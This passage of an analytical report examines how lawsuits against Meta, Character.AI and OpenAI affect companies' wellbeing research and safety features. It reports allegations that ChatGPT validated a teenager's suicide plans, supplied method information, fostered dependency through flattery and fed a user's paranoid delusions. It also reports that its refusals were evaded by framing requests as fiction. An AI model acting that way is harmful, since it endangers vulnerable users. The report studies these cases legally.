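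A company that measured only engagement would have had less to hand over, but its usage figures could still have counted against it, as such figures did in Kaley's case. The judge cited Meta's usage data in finding that the top 1 per cent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. The notifications slide was also about time spent.

The evidence that social media had harmed children came mostly from outside Meta. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Ward used a 2023 state survey of students, adjusted for other factors it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. The estimate deserves some caution because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more, and because it covers all platforms, not just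 Meta's. Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought their analysis was too restrictive and accepted Ward's, along with testimony from doctors and state officials.

Meta's knowledge probably mattered more to the jury's penalty than to the judge's fund. A law professor interviewed by Knauth and Novak Jones describes the $5,000 penalty as one for "willful" violations, and it is hard to prove that a company wilfully hid a risk it had never studied. New Mexico's nuisance statute also requires that the company acted "knowingly", but the older common law of nuisance does not, and Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. Had Meta not known of the risks, it might have avoided the $375 million penalty, about 40 per cent of its $942 million total, but it would probably still have had to pay into the fund.

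### The allegations that Meta suppressed research

Other legal disputes concern research that Meta allegedly stopped or softened. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a filing by school districts suing Meta in federal court. The filing describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined the effects of deactivating an account. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on negative media coverage, although some of its staff thought the finding was sound. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped because the study's method was flawed.

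The flaw may have been real, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. But every study of this kind has that problem. A company that wanted an answer could have run a longer trial or measured something less subjective, such as sleep.

In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality products. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to the Washington Post, the group alleged that Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes blocking research on children's safety after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. They also alleged that a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother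 in virtual reality. Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and wellbeing, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

A District of Columbia ruling the following month connects the advice most directly to liability. The District was suing Meta over harm to children and wanted to see what the company's lawyers had told its researchers. Courts normally keep such advice confidential, but not if a client sought it to further a crime or fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams applied that exception, citing evidence that the lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" findings to limit Meta's liability. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling decided only whether the District could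 use the documents, not whether Meta had committed fraud.

Biedscheid made no finding on these allegations, and the documents he cites are evidence against the broadest version of them. "Late Night Use" and "Youth Well-being" both date from after Haugen's leak, so at least some Meta researchers were still studying these questions and recording unwelcome findings. If the allegations are true, Meta's lawyers narrowed its research but did not end it. The lawyers may have feared press coverage and congressional scrutiny as much as lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much of the caution came from liability.

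### Why a company might choose not to know

The law professor Wendy Wagner described the underlying incentive in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), which is about chemicals and similar products. An injured person has to prove that the product can cause the injury, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to run the tests that would show it. A manufacturer that runs them pays for evidence that may be used to sue it, and without them the evidence may never exist and the lawsuit may fail. Wagner proposed that courts shift the burden of proof when a manufacturer has not done minimum safety testing, so that the manufacturer has to show that its product did not cause the harm.

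The invented figures from earlier show when ignorance pays. A product with 100 serious harms a year, a 1 per cent chance of payment for each and an average payment of $5 million has an expected liability of $5 million. Suppose a $1 million study has an even chance of finding a danger. If it finds none, liability stays the same. If it finds one, the company fixes it and cuts harms to 60, but the study raises the chance of payment to 2 per cent, so liability is $6 million. The expected cost of doing the study, in millions of dollars, is

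0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 6.5

The company saves $1.5 million by not looking, and gives up an even chance of preventing 40 serious harms a year.

The usual reply to Wagner is that companies can also be liable for what they should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. Kaley's jury also had to consider what Meta and YouTube should have known, so ignorance alone would not have been a defence. If this rule means that a company that never did the study has a 2 per cent chance of having to pay, its expected liability is $10 million, and the study is easily worth the money. In this example, skipping the study saves money only if that chance is below 1.3 per cent.

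Biedscheid took a similar approach to Meta's AI chatbots. Meta's lawyers had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around safety tools, but then "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers were not using the chatbots as intended. He held, without needing an internal study, that Meta should have expected people to use its chatbots in harmful ways.

The reply's weakness is that somebody still has to prove what the missing study would have found. New Mexico could prove it because the state surveys its own pupils and because academics have studied social media for years. That would be harder with a new chatbot whose conversations only the company can read, so Wagner's argument is stronger for AI products than it was for Instagram.

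The New Mexico case could discourage companies from studying wellbeing, depending on how their lawyers interpret it. The jury punished Meta for failing to tell users about risks, and a company that publishes what it learns is much less exposed to that claim. But publishing would also have lost Meta users, since the jury's figure of 75,000 included young people who would have stayed away if Meta had informed them. A company that never does the research has no findings to warn users about and creates no proof that it withheld a warning, and some lawyers will surely recommend this.

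Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep open the tools that let outside researchers study its platforms. University research boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies. This order gives Meta less to gain from remaining ignorant of its platforms' effects, but none of his orders requires Meta to continue its own studies of wellbeing.

### What the judge ordered and refused

The orders apply to Facebook and Instagram users in New Mexico and last five years.

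| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At most 90 hours a month across both platforms for under-18s | |
| Notifications | None for under-18s from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions for messages from connections and urgent alerts | |
| Feed design | Like counts hidden for under-18s unless a parent agrees | Removal of autoplay and infinite scroll; any change to algorithms |
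| Warnings | A banner linking to safety information, weekly for under-18s and monthly for adults; daily screens about safe use during a new young user's first 30 days | |
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s; none with adults that simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor | |
| Contact with adults | No recommending children's accounts to adults they are not connected with, and no messages from those adults | A ban on end-to-end encryption on Facebook; any order covering WhatsApp |
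| Age checks | Better age prediction, and proof of age from users whom Meta suspects are under 13 | Identity documents or a court hearing to prove a young child's age |
| Supervision | A public report to the court twice a year | An independent child safety monitor |

The limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day. Someone who spends 290 minutes a day on Facebook uses it for about 145 hours a month, so the limit would cut the heaviest users' time by more than a third. Most teenagers would probably never reach it, and because the limit is monthly, those who do could still spend a whole Saturday on Instagram. Meta's settlement with the states three weeks later set a stricter limit of two hours a day.

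Biedscheid took many of these measures from Meta's own proposals. He noted that Meta had greatly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit, and barred it from weakening any minimum protection for five years without the state's consent or his permission. A company that experiments with a wellbeing feature while a lawsuit is pending may therefore be unable to drop the feature if it works badly. But Meta also greatly influenced the remedy by offering proposals, which were milder than the state's.

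Biedscheid wanted the warnings to plainly describe the risks and the tools for dealing with them. He wrote that he did not intend to frighten anyone or to require "engagement damaging warnings".

### Paragraph 173 and the choice of metrics

Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement". Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had told the court that Meta could set different goals for the systems that choose what people see. It could give more weight to safety and wellbeing, ask users more often what they value, or measure results over longer periods than its usual experiments do. Yet in paragraph 173 Biedscheid granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

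The judge reasoned that the state's requests were too vague to enforce, and that granting them would interfere with Meta's business so much that it would be like putting a factory into receivership. They would also change how Meta displays content, which he thought would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorney general had also wanted autoplay and infinite scroll removed. The judge refused to order changes to those features for similar reasons, and because Meta's competitors, who use them too, were not part of the case.

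Under paragraph 173, Meta may keep training its algorithms to maximise time spent. The judgment limits some of the results, such as total hours and notifications at night, but doesn't require Meta to change the goal. Like Kaley's damages, the fund is a fixed sum, so Meta would still owe all $567 million if it switched to a measure of wellbeing. The judge made engagement more expensive for Meta but gave the company almost no financial reason to replace it as a goal.

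The factory comparison also works least well here. A factory can usually filter its smoke and go on making the same product. Meta's product is a feed that people find hard to put down, and the judge found that this feed is also a source of the harm, so a court that may not change the product can do little about that source. Biedscheid had already held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for these designs. Meta therefore has to pay for the effects of features that the judge doubted he could lawfully order it to change.

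In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley says that leaving these features alone was disappointing, though she supported hiding the like counts. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics says in the same article that the evidence against any one feature will look weaker than the evidence against all of them together. This is a problem for courts that rule on features one by one, and for a company that tests them one by one, since the company could conclude that each is harmless and miss their combined effect.

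A state could avoid some of the judge's objections by asking for a measurable change, such as giving users' own ratings of their time a fixed weight in the ranking. A legislature could also impose the same rule on every platform. The First Amendment and Section 230 would remain obstacles to both approaches.

### The appeal

Meta has said it will appeal. After the jury's verdict in March, its head of global litigation strategy, Ethan Davis, said that the New Mexico and California cases "threaten to erode fundamental principles of free speech", according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*. If Meta posts a bond, the five years of restrictions pause during any appeal, so teenagers in New Mexico may wait a long time for them.

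The fund looks more vulnerable on appeal than the jury's penalty. Biedscheid acknowledged that he could find no New Mexico case of a court creating such a fund, and relied on decisions from elsewhere about lead paint and opioids. The penalty rests on what Zweifel-Keegan calls "a basic deception claim", and the jury counted people who had used the platforms without proper information, not everyone who might have seen a statement. If the appeal court strikes down the fund and upholds the penalty, Meta will have paid for misleading young people about its platforms but not for designing them to hold their attention.

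## The lawsuits over ChatGPT and the features cited in them

The lawyers suing Meta mostly attacked features that hold people's attention. Families suing AI chatbot makers attack such features too, but they also cite features that a company might build to protect users, such as software that detects talk of self-harm. A company like Haven's can learn little so far about how courts treat those protective features, because no lawsuit over ChatGPT seems to have reached a jury.

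### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that the app passed its characters off as real people, and even as a lover, and that her son's mental health declined severely after he started using it. Like Banter, the app offered entertainment, so her case did not depend on a benefit claim.

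Character Technologies replied that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead, including the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, along with the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

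Conway's order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treats Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A chatbot telling lonely teenagers that it loves them is harder to classify, because the company designed the behavior but the harm comes through words.

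The ruling established only that Garcia's allegations could support a claim if they were true, and other courts don't have to follow it. The law professor Eric Goldman expected it to bring more lawsuits, but warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and expression.

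### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC gave their fullest account of the case in the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025. The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. They also allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother, gave him information about suicide methods and validated his plans. Their claims include design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence.

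OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and noted that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

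The misuse defence looks weak against the strict liability claims, because California's test covers foreseeable misuse. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it had foreseen them. Causation is the better defence, though the Raines, like Kaley, need only show that the product was a substantial factor in the harm.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). They include *Raine* and a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas who died by suicide in July 2025. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits, which the organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed in San Francisco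 on 14 October and expect to join the rest.

The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. The latest reported step came in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). He does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

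Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's suit is among the coordinated cases, and the family has a separate suit in federal court. A judge has let the family's suit continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not find OpenAI responsible in that ruling.

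### Detecting self-harm

OpenAI runs software that scores messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. Edelson PC allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Yet OpenAI did not end the conversations, notify his parents or insist that he talk to a person. The lawyers cite ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted books as proof that OpenAI knew how to build a hard stop.

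The detector helps the Raines argue that OpenAI knew about the danger. This matters most for punitive damages, which require them to show something like conscious disregard of users' safety. A jury would probably be angrier with a company whose software flagged a boy 377 times than with one that had no such software.

A company that responded by removing its detector would still face a claim for not having one, however, because the Raines' lawyers argue that a reasonable company would have built hard stops for conversations about suicide, as well as age checks and parental controls. The complaint in *Raine* is about OpenAI's failure to act on what it detected, and the easiest way to avoid that complaint is to act. Even a company that intervened only above 90 per cent confidence would have had 23 opportunities to do so.

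These figures are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew than they appear. A score shows little about what the company knew if no employee read it. The lawyers also say that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which means only that OpenAI could have known about them.

The lawyers' numbers are also hard to reconcile. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the family's side, puts Adam's use in April at 300 chats a day, with self-harm language in 17 per cent of them. That is about 357 such chats a week, but the detector was flagging just over 20 messages a week. Either the detector missed most of them or the lawyers counted much more loosely. The detector did miss at least one obvious sign when it gave a self-harm risk score of zero to a photograph Adam uploaded on the night he died. Such misses help the Raines argue that the detector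 was defective, but make it harder for them to argue that OpenAI knew Adam was at risk.

### The instruction not to quit the conversation

OpenAI publishes guidelines for how its models should behave, now called the Model Spec. The Raines' lawyers base much of their case on changes to the guidance about self-harm.

| Date | Guidance |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
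| May 2024 | Give users space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Similar advice, now with "never change or quit the conversation"; self-harm is absent from the list of disallowed content and appears under "Take extra care in risky situations" |

Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The lawyers argue that a reasonable company would have kept the earlier refusals or built in automatic shutdowns and referrals. The plaintiffs are challenging a change that OpenAI could describe as an attempt to support people in distress.

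The lawyers overstate how much the guidance changed. They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they reproduce covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not obviously asking for such content. *News Alert* also presents the February 2025 revision as downgrading the ban on encouraging self-harm. But even according to the amended complaint, ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" under this revision.

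A flat refusal can also do harm. A person who discloses suicidal thoughts for the first time and is told "I can't answer that" may not try again. In an open letter quoted by Edelson PC, clinicians recommended something different from both versions. They wanted ChatGPT to immediately state that it is not human and can't provide the support the user needs, then direct the user to a crisis line and to someone they trust.

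Still, the instruction never to quit was a bad one if OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. It applied both to users who wanted to be heard and to users who kept returning to methods. A company that measures engagement also benefits from longer conversations. The wording alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI was following clinical advice or trying to keep people talking, and the internal documents that could show this are not yet public.

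The lawyers also cite the steep rise in Adam's use after February 2025 as evidence of motive. This evidence is weak, because the instruction not to quit the conversation was already in force when he started using ChatGPT. His use may also have risen because he was getting worse.

If the Raines win on this point, companies will have a reason to make their chatbots refuse as soon as a user mentions suicide. Refusing would reduce engagement and legal risk, but it would also take away whatever support the conversation offered. Of all the allegations against OpenAI, this one could most discourage companies from building something helpful.

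### Empathy and memory

ChatGPT's memory feature saves details about users and draws on them in later conversations. OpenAI turned it on by default, and the Raines allege that it recorded Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". Their lawyers say that memory, the chatbot's warm style and its flattery of users were all designed to foster psychological dependency. As in the case against infinite scroll, the plaintiffs object to a feature that keeps people using the product.

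Edelson PC also object that OpenAI did not use memory to protect Adam. They argue that a reasonable system would have recognised an emergency from everything he had said over several months. A chatbot without memory could not do that, so this objection is about a missed chance to help. A company could meet both objections by having its chatbot remember signs of danger but not use personal details to seem like a friend. That would be difficult to engineer, but the two demands are compatible.

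Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly rejected the charge about engagement. When he announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would soon be able to act more like a friend, he wrote that it would do so only for users who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". OpenAI had earlier admitted that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, gave responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission helps the plaintiffs argue that the design was defective, but it does not show why OpenAI designed the model that way.

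A more unusual allegation is that OpenAI practised psychology without the licence California requires. The state defines psychotherapy broadly enough to include using psychological methods to help someone change their feelings, attitudes or behaviour. The Raines' lawyers say that ChatGPT did this through open-ended questions and "clinical empathy", and Shamblin's parents make a similar allegation. The plaintiffs do not need to show that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a therapist, so Banter's company could face the same claim if its chatbot comforted a sad user.

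This allegation goes further than the others because it would make skilful emotional support unlawful even when it worked. Read literally, the definition might also cover a self-help book. The allegation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case, since the Raines blame ChatGPT for failing to recognise and respond to a crisis, which is much of what a therapist does. No court seems to have ruled on it in the ChatGPT cases. If a court accepted it, a company could not protect itself by avoiding claims about its chatbot's benefits and would have to make the chatbot colder.

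Conway's distinction in *Garcia* would probably help the plaintiffs more with their claims about memory than with those about empathy. Turning memory on by default is a design choice regardless of what the chatbot writes, while a sentence such as "I'm here for you" is much closer to expression.

### Referrals to crisis lines

OpenAI's main evidence of care is the statement in its filing that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025). The family's lawyers call the referrals perfunctory. They say ChatGPT often gave no warning, and that Adam could get past a refusal by claiming his question was for a story.

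Both accounts could be true. If each of 100 referrals had answered a different flagged message, which neither side has shown, ChatGPT would have given a referral in response to about 27 per cent of the 377. OpenAI could describe that as persistence while the Raines questioned how ChatGPT handled the other 73 per cent.

Edelson PC, the Raines' lawyers, also argue that ChatGPT's referrals to crisis lines made matters worse. In the claim for negligent failure to warn, they allege that the referrals "created a false impression of safety" while ChatGPT continued the conversation. This argument resembles the rule on voluntary undertakings, under which a golf course that sounds a storm warning has to do so carefully. But the Raines make no separate claim under that rule, and one would be difficult to prove. They did not know about the conversations, so they could not have relied on the referrals.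 They would have to show that Adam did, or that the referrals increased the danger.

The plaintiffs object that the referrals failed, and they wanted more forceful ones. A company that offered no referrals would be in a worse position, because it would lose its best evidence that it had tried to help. For this feature, liability seems to encourage companies to help, though it may also lead them to show a phone number to people who do not need one, because each message could be used as evidence in court.

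### Whether later improvements count as proof

A company that improves its product after someone is hurt may worry that a jury will treat the improvement as an admission of fault. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff may not use a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

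California has a similar rule for negligence, but the state's Supreme Court made an exception for strict liability in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Ault was injured in a crash and blamed the vehicle's aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to a stronger iron one, and the court allowed the jury to hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a dangerous product unchanged just to keep evidence from one plaintiff, because it would then face many more lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

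The *Raine* jury could therefore hear about OpenAI's later safeguards, including the parental controls it announced soon after the lawsuit, when considering strict liability. The judge could tell jurors to disregard that evidence when deciding negligence, though people are not good at doing so. The exception depends on the court accepting that ChatGPT is a product. It would not apply if only the negligence claims survived, as happened in Kaley's case.

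A hypothetical example shows when the reasoning in *Ault* holds. Suppose a company faces 20 pending claims worth $5 million each, and adding a safeguard raises its chance of losing each one by ten percentage points. This adds $10 million to its expected liability. If the safeguard also prevents 40 serious harms a year, and one in ten would have led to a $5 million payment, it saves $20 million a year, so the company should add it. With 200 pending claims, the added liability is $100 million, which takes five years to recover. The reasoning is therefore least reliable for a company that, unlike OpenAI, has many old cases and few new users.

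Neither rule helps a company for long, because both protect only measures taken after the injury in question. The parental controls came after Adam's death, but they are part of the product for a teenager harmed in 2026, whose lawyers can freely argue that they were too weak. The Raines' lawyers already call them superficial, because parents have to find and activate them.

The law gives less protection to what a company publishes about its product's faults. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It had also published test results for GPT-5, its next major model. According to the Raines' lawyers, these suggest GPT-4o scored 100 per cent at handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. The lawyers use both publications as evidence that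 OpenAI had tested the model badly and hidden a known flaw. A judge may well admit them even under the stricter federal rule, because they describe the product rather than change it.

This does deter candour, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI's publications came too late to warn Adam, but they could help OpenAI in later cases by showing that it had told the public about the weakness.

### The duty to warn about violent users

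Survivors and families of people killed in two mass shootings have also sued OpenAI. Two people died in the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, and several suits over it are pending. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of releasing a product that "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. In a suit by the family of Tiru Chabba, who died in the shooting, lawyers argue that the OpenAI Foundation existed to place strong safeguards on AI but put engagement and profit first, according to CyberScoop.

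In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The following month the widow of one victim argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not seem to have ruled on either argument.

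OpenAI made the argument more fully on 7 December, in the lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where eight people died in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denied having the "special duty to warn" that therapists have under *Tarasoff*.

This defence gives companies a good reason not to promise therapy. A company that advertised its chatbot as a therapist, as Haven's company might be tempted to do, would find it harder to deny having a therapist's duties. The allegation of unlicensed therapy in *Raine* and *Shamblin* threatens OpenAI for the same reason, since a court that accepted it might then question why OpenAI should have none of those duties.

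The argument about what OpenAI could have known gives companies a reason to monitor less. It is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge than about Florida, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and had considered telling the police but decided against it. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. By those figures the safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs can also present each refusal as a time when OpenAI's own system detected that something was wrong.

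Even if OpenAI won completely on the duty to warn, these cases might not end. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack, so they can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger and owed the victims a duty of care even without a special relationship. Detection therefore adds less liability than it first appears to, because a company that monitored nothing would still face claims over what its chatbot wrote.

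### The states' lawsuits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The eight suits are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite its flattery and imitation of emotion as ways of increasing engagement.

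Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with the words "Not so", with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page about parental controls. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare its sale in the state a public nuisance. Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that in September the state also asked for a temporary halt to the development of new models until OpenAI adds safety measures. No decision on that request has been reported, and none of the nine states seems to have a trial date.

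Consumer protection claims are easier to prove than the families' claims in one respect, because a state generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead people, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore be little help against them. The penalties can also be very large, as they were for Meta in New Mexico.

The states' examples of misleading reassurance include OpenAI's status as a non-profit, the age ratings on its app, and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The pledge is the most troubling example. A company can't break a promise it never made, so the claim gives companies a reason to commit to less. But a pledge that nobody enforces does little for the public, and OpenAI could have avoided this part of the claim by keeping its pledge.

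OpenAI could in principle address the states' objections to its claims about safeguards by keeping every safeguard and describing it more modestly. So far, it has instead responded to the suits by saying that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", a claim the states could also challenge if it is exaggerated.

Federal regulators are examining similar questions. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, while investigating possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, and the FTC has not said publicly which statements it doubts. Anthropic has nevertheless said that the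 investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

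## What AI companies launched, limited and disclaimed under legal pressure

Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly added safeguards rather than removing the features cited in the chatbot lawsuits, while denying that their chatbots diagnose or treat anything. Character Technologies made the clearest withdrawal by closing its app's main function to minors.

### Time spent and return visits

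In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The same day, ChatGPT began asking users in long sessions whether it was a good time for a break, with the options "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

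OpenAI also wrote that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits also measure engagement, and they are high for a lonely person who opens the chatbot every night. OpenAI argues that people who get real help will keep subscribing. People who have become dependent will also keep subscribing, and OpenAI can't distinguish the two groups by counting return visits.

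This statement came about three weeks before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit can't have prompted it. Plaintiffs can still quote it, and if internal documents ever showed that OpenAI rewarded its staff for longer sessions, a state could call the statement deceptive.

### Eight steps and the legal events before them

OpenAI announced its next safeguards in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) and its health feature in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). It later announced alerts to a chosen friend or relative in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a wider release of the health feature in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and a mode for teenagers in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Anthropic described its safeguards in December 2025.

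| Company and date | Built or withdrawn | Benefit claimed | Limit or disclaimer | Legal event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 4 August 2025 | Break reminders | Helps people "thrive" | "We don’t always get it right" | Illinois banned AI therapy that month |
| OpenAI, 29 September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts about self-harm | Lets a parent step in | "not foolproof" | The Raines had sued in August |
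| Character Technologies, 29 October 2025 | Open-ended chat closed to under-18s | Safety of teenagers | Other features stayed open to them | California had enacted its chatbot law that month |
| Anthropic, 18 December 2025 | Published safeguards on self-harm and flattery | Empathy and honesty about being an AI | Separate notice: no substitute for professional care | New York's law on companion chatbots had taken effect in November |
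| OpenAI, 7 January 2026 | ChatGPT Health, for a small test group | Users feel "more informed, prepared, and confident" | "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" | The FDA had revised its wellness guidance the day before |
| OpenAI, 7 May 2026 | Trusted Contact | "another layer of support" | "does not replace professional care or crisis services" | Jury verdicts against Meta in March |
| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | Health feature opened to US adults | Users ask better questions and take a more active role | "can still make mistakes" | A man had sued the day before to halt it |
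| OpenAI, 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Learning, and "stronger built-in safety protections" | No explicit disclaimer | Florida had sued OpenAI in June |

Medical disclaimers show the law's effect on benefit claims most clearly. Anthropic states that Claude is "not intended to diagnose or treat" medical conditions, and OpenAI used almost the same wording for ChatGPT Health. Both disclaimers use language similar to the legal definition of a medical device.

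OpenAI has been bolder in its claims about safety. Two months after Florida accused it of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, it advertised stronger protections for teenagers, without any caveat like its earlier admission that guardrails are "not foolproof". If consumer protection suits discourage companies from calling their products safe, they had not had that effect on OpenAI by August 2026.

Anthropic does not seem to have faced a lawsuit over a user's death, but it built similar features, offering Claude's users a directory of crisis helplines and a free safety plan. A company evidently doesn't have to be sued before it adds such features, although Anthropic could have learned from the complaints against its competitors.

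### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact lets an adult ChatGPT user name one other adult, who has a week to accept the role. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI says it tries to do in under an hour. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

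The rule on voluntary undertakings makes it legally risky to offer alerts like these. A woman who agrees to be her brother's contact may worry about him less because she expects an alert. If no alert comes and he dies, she could argue that she relied on OpenAI. OpenAI launched the feature anyway, with a dozen coordinated lawsuits pending against it, which is good evidence that the rule does not stop a large company from building protective features.

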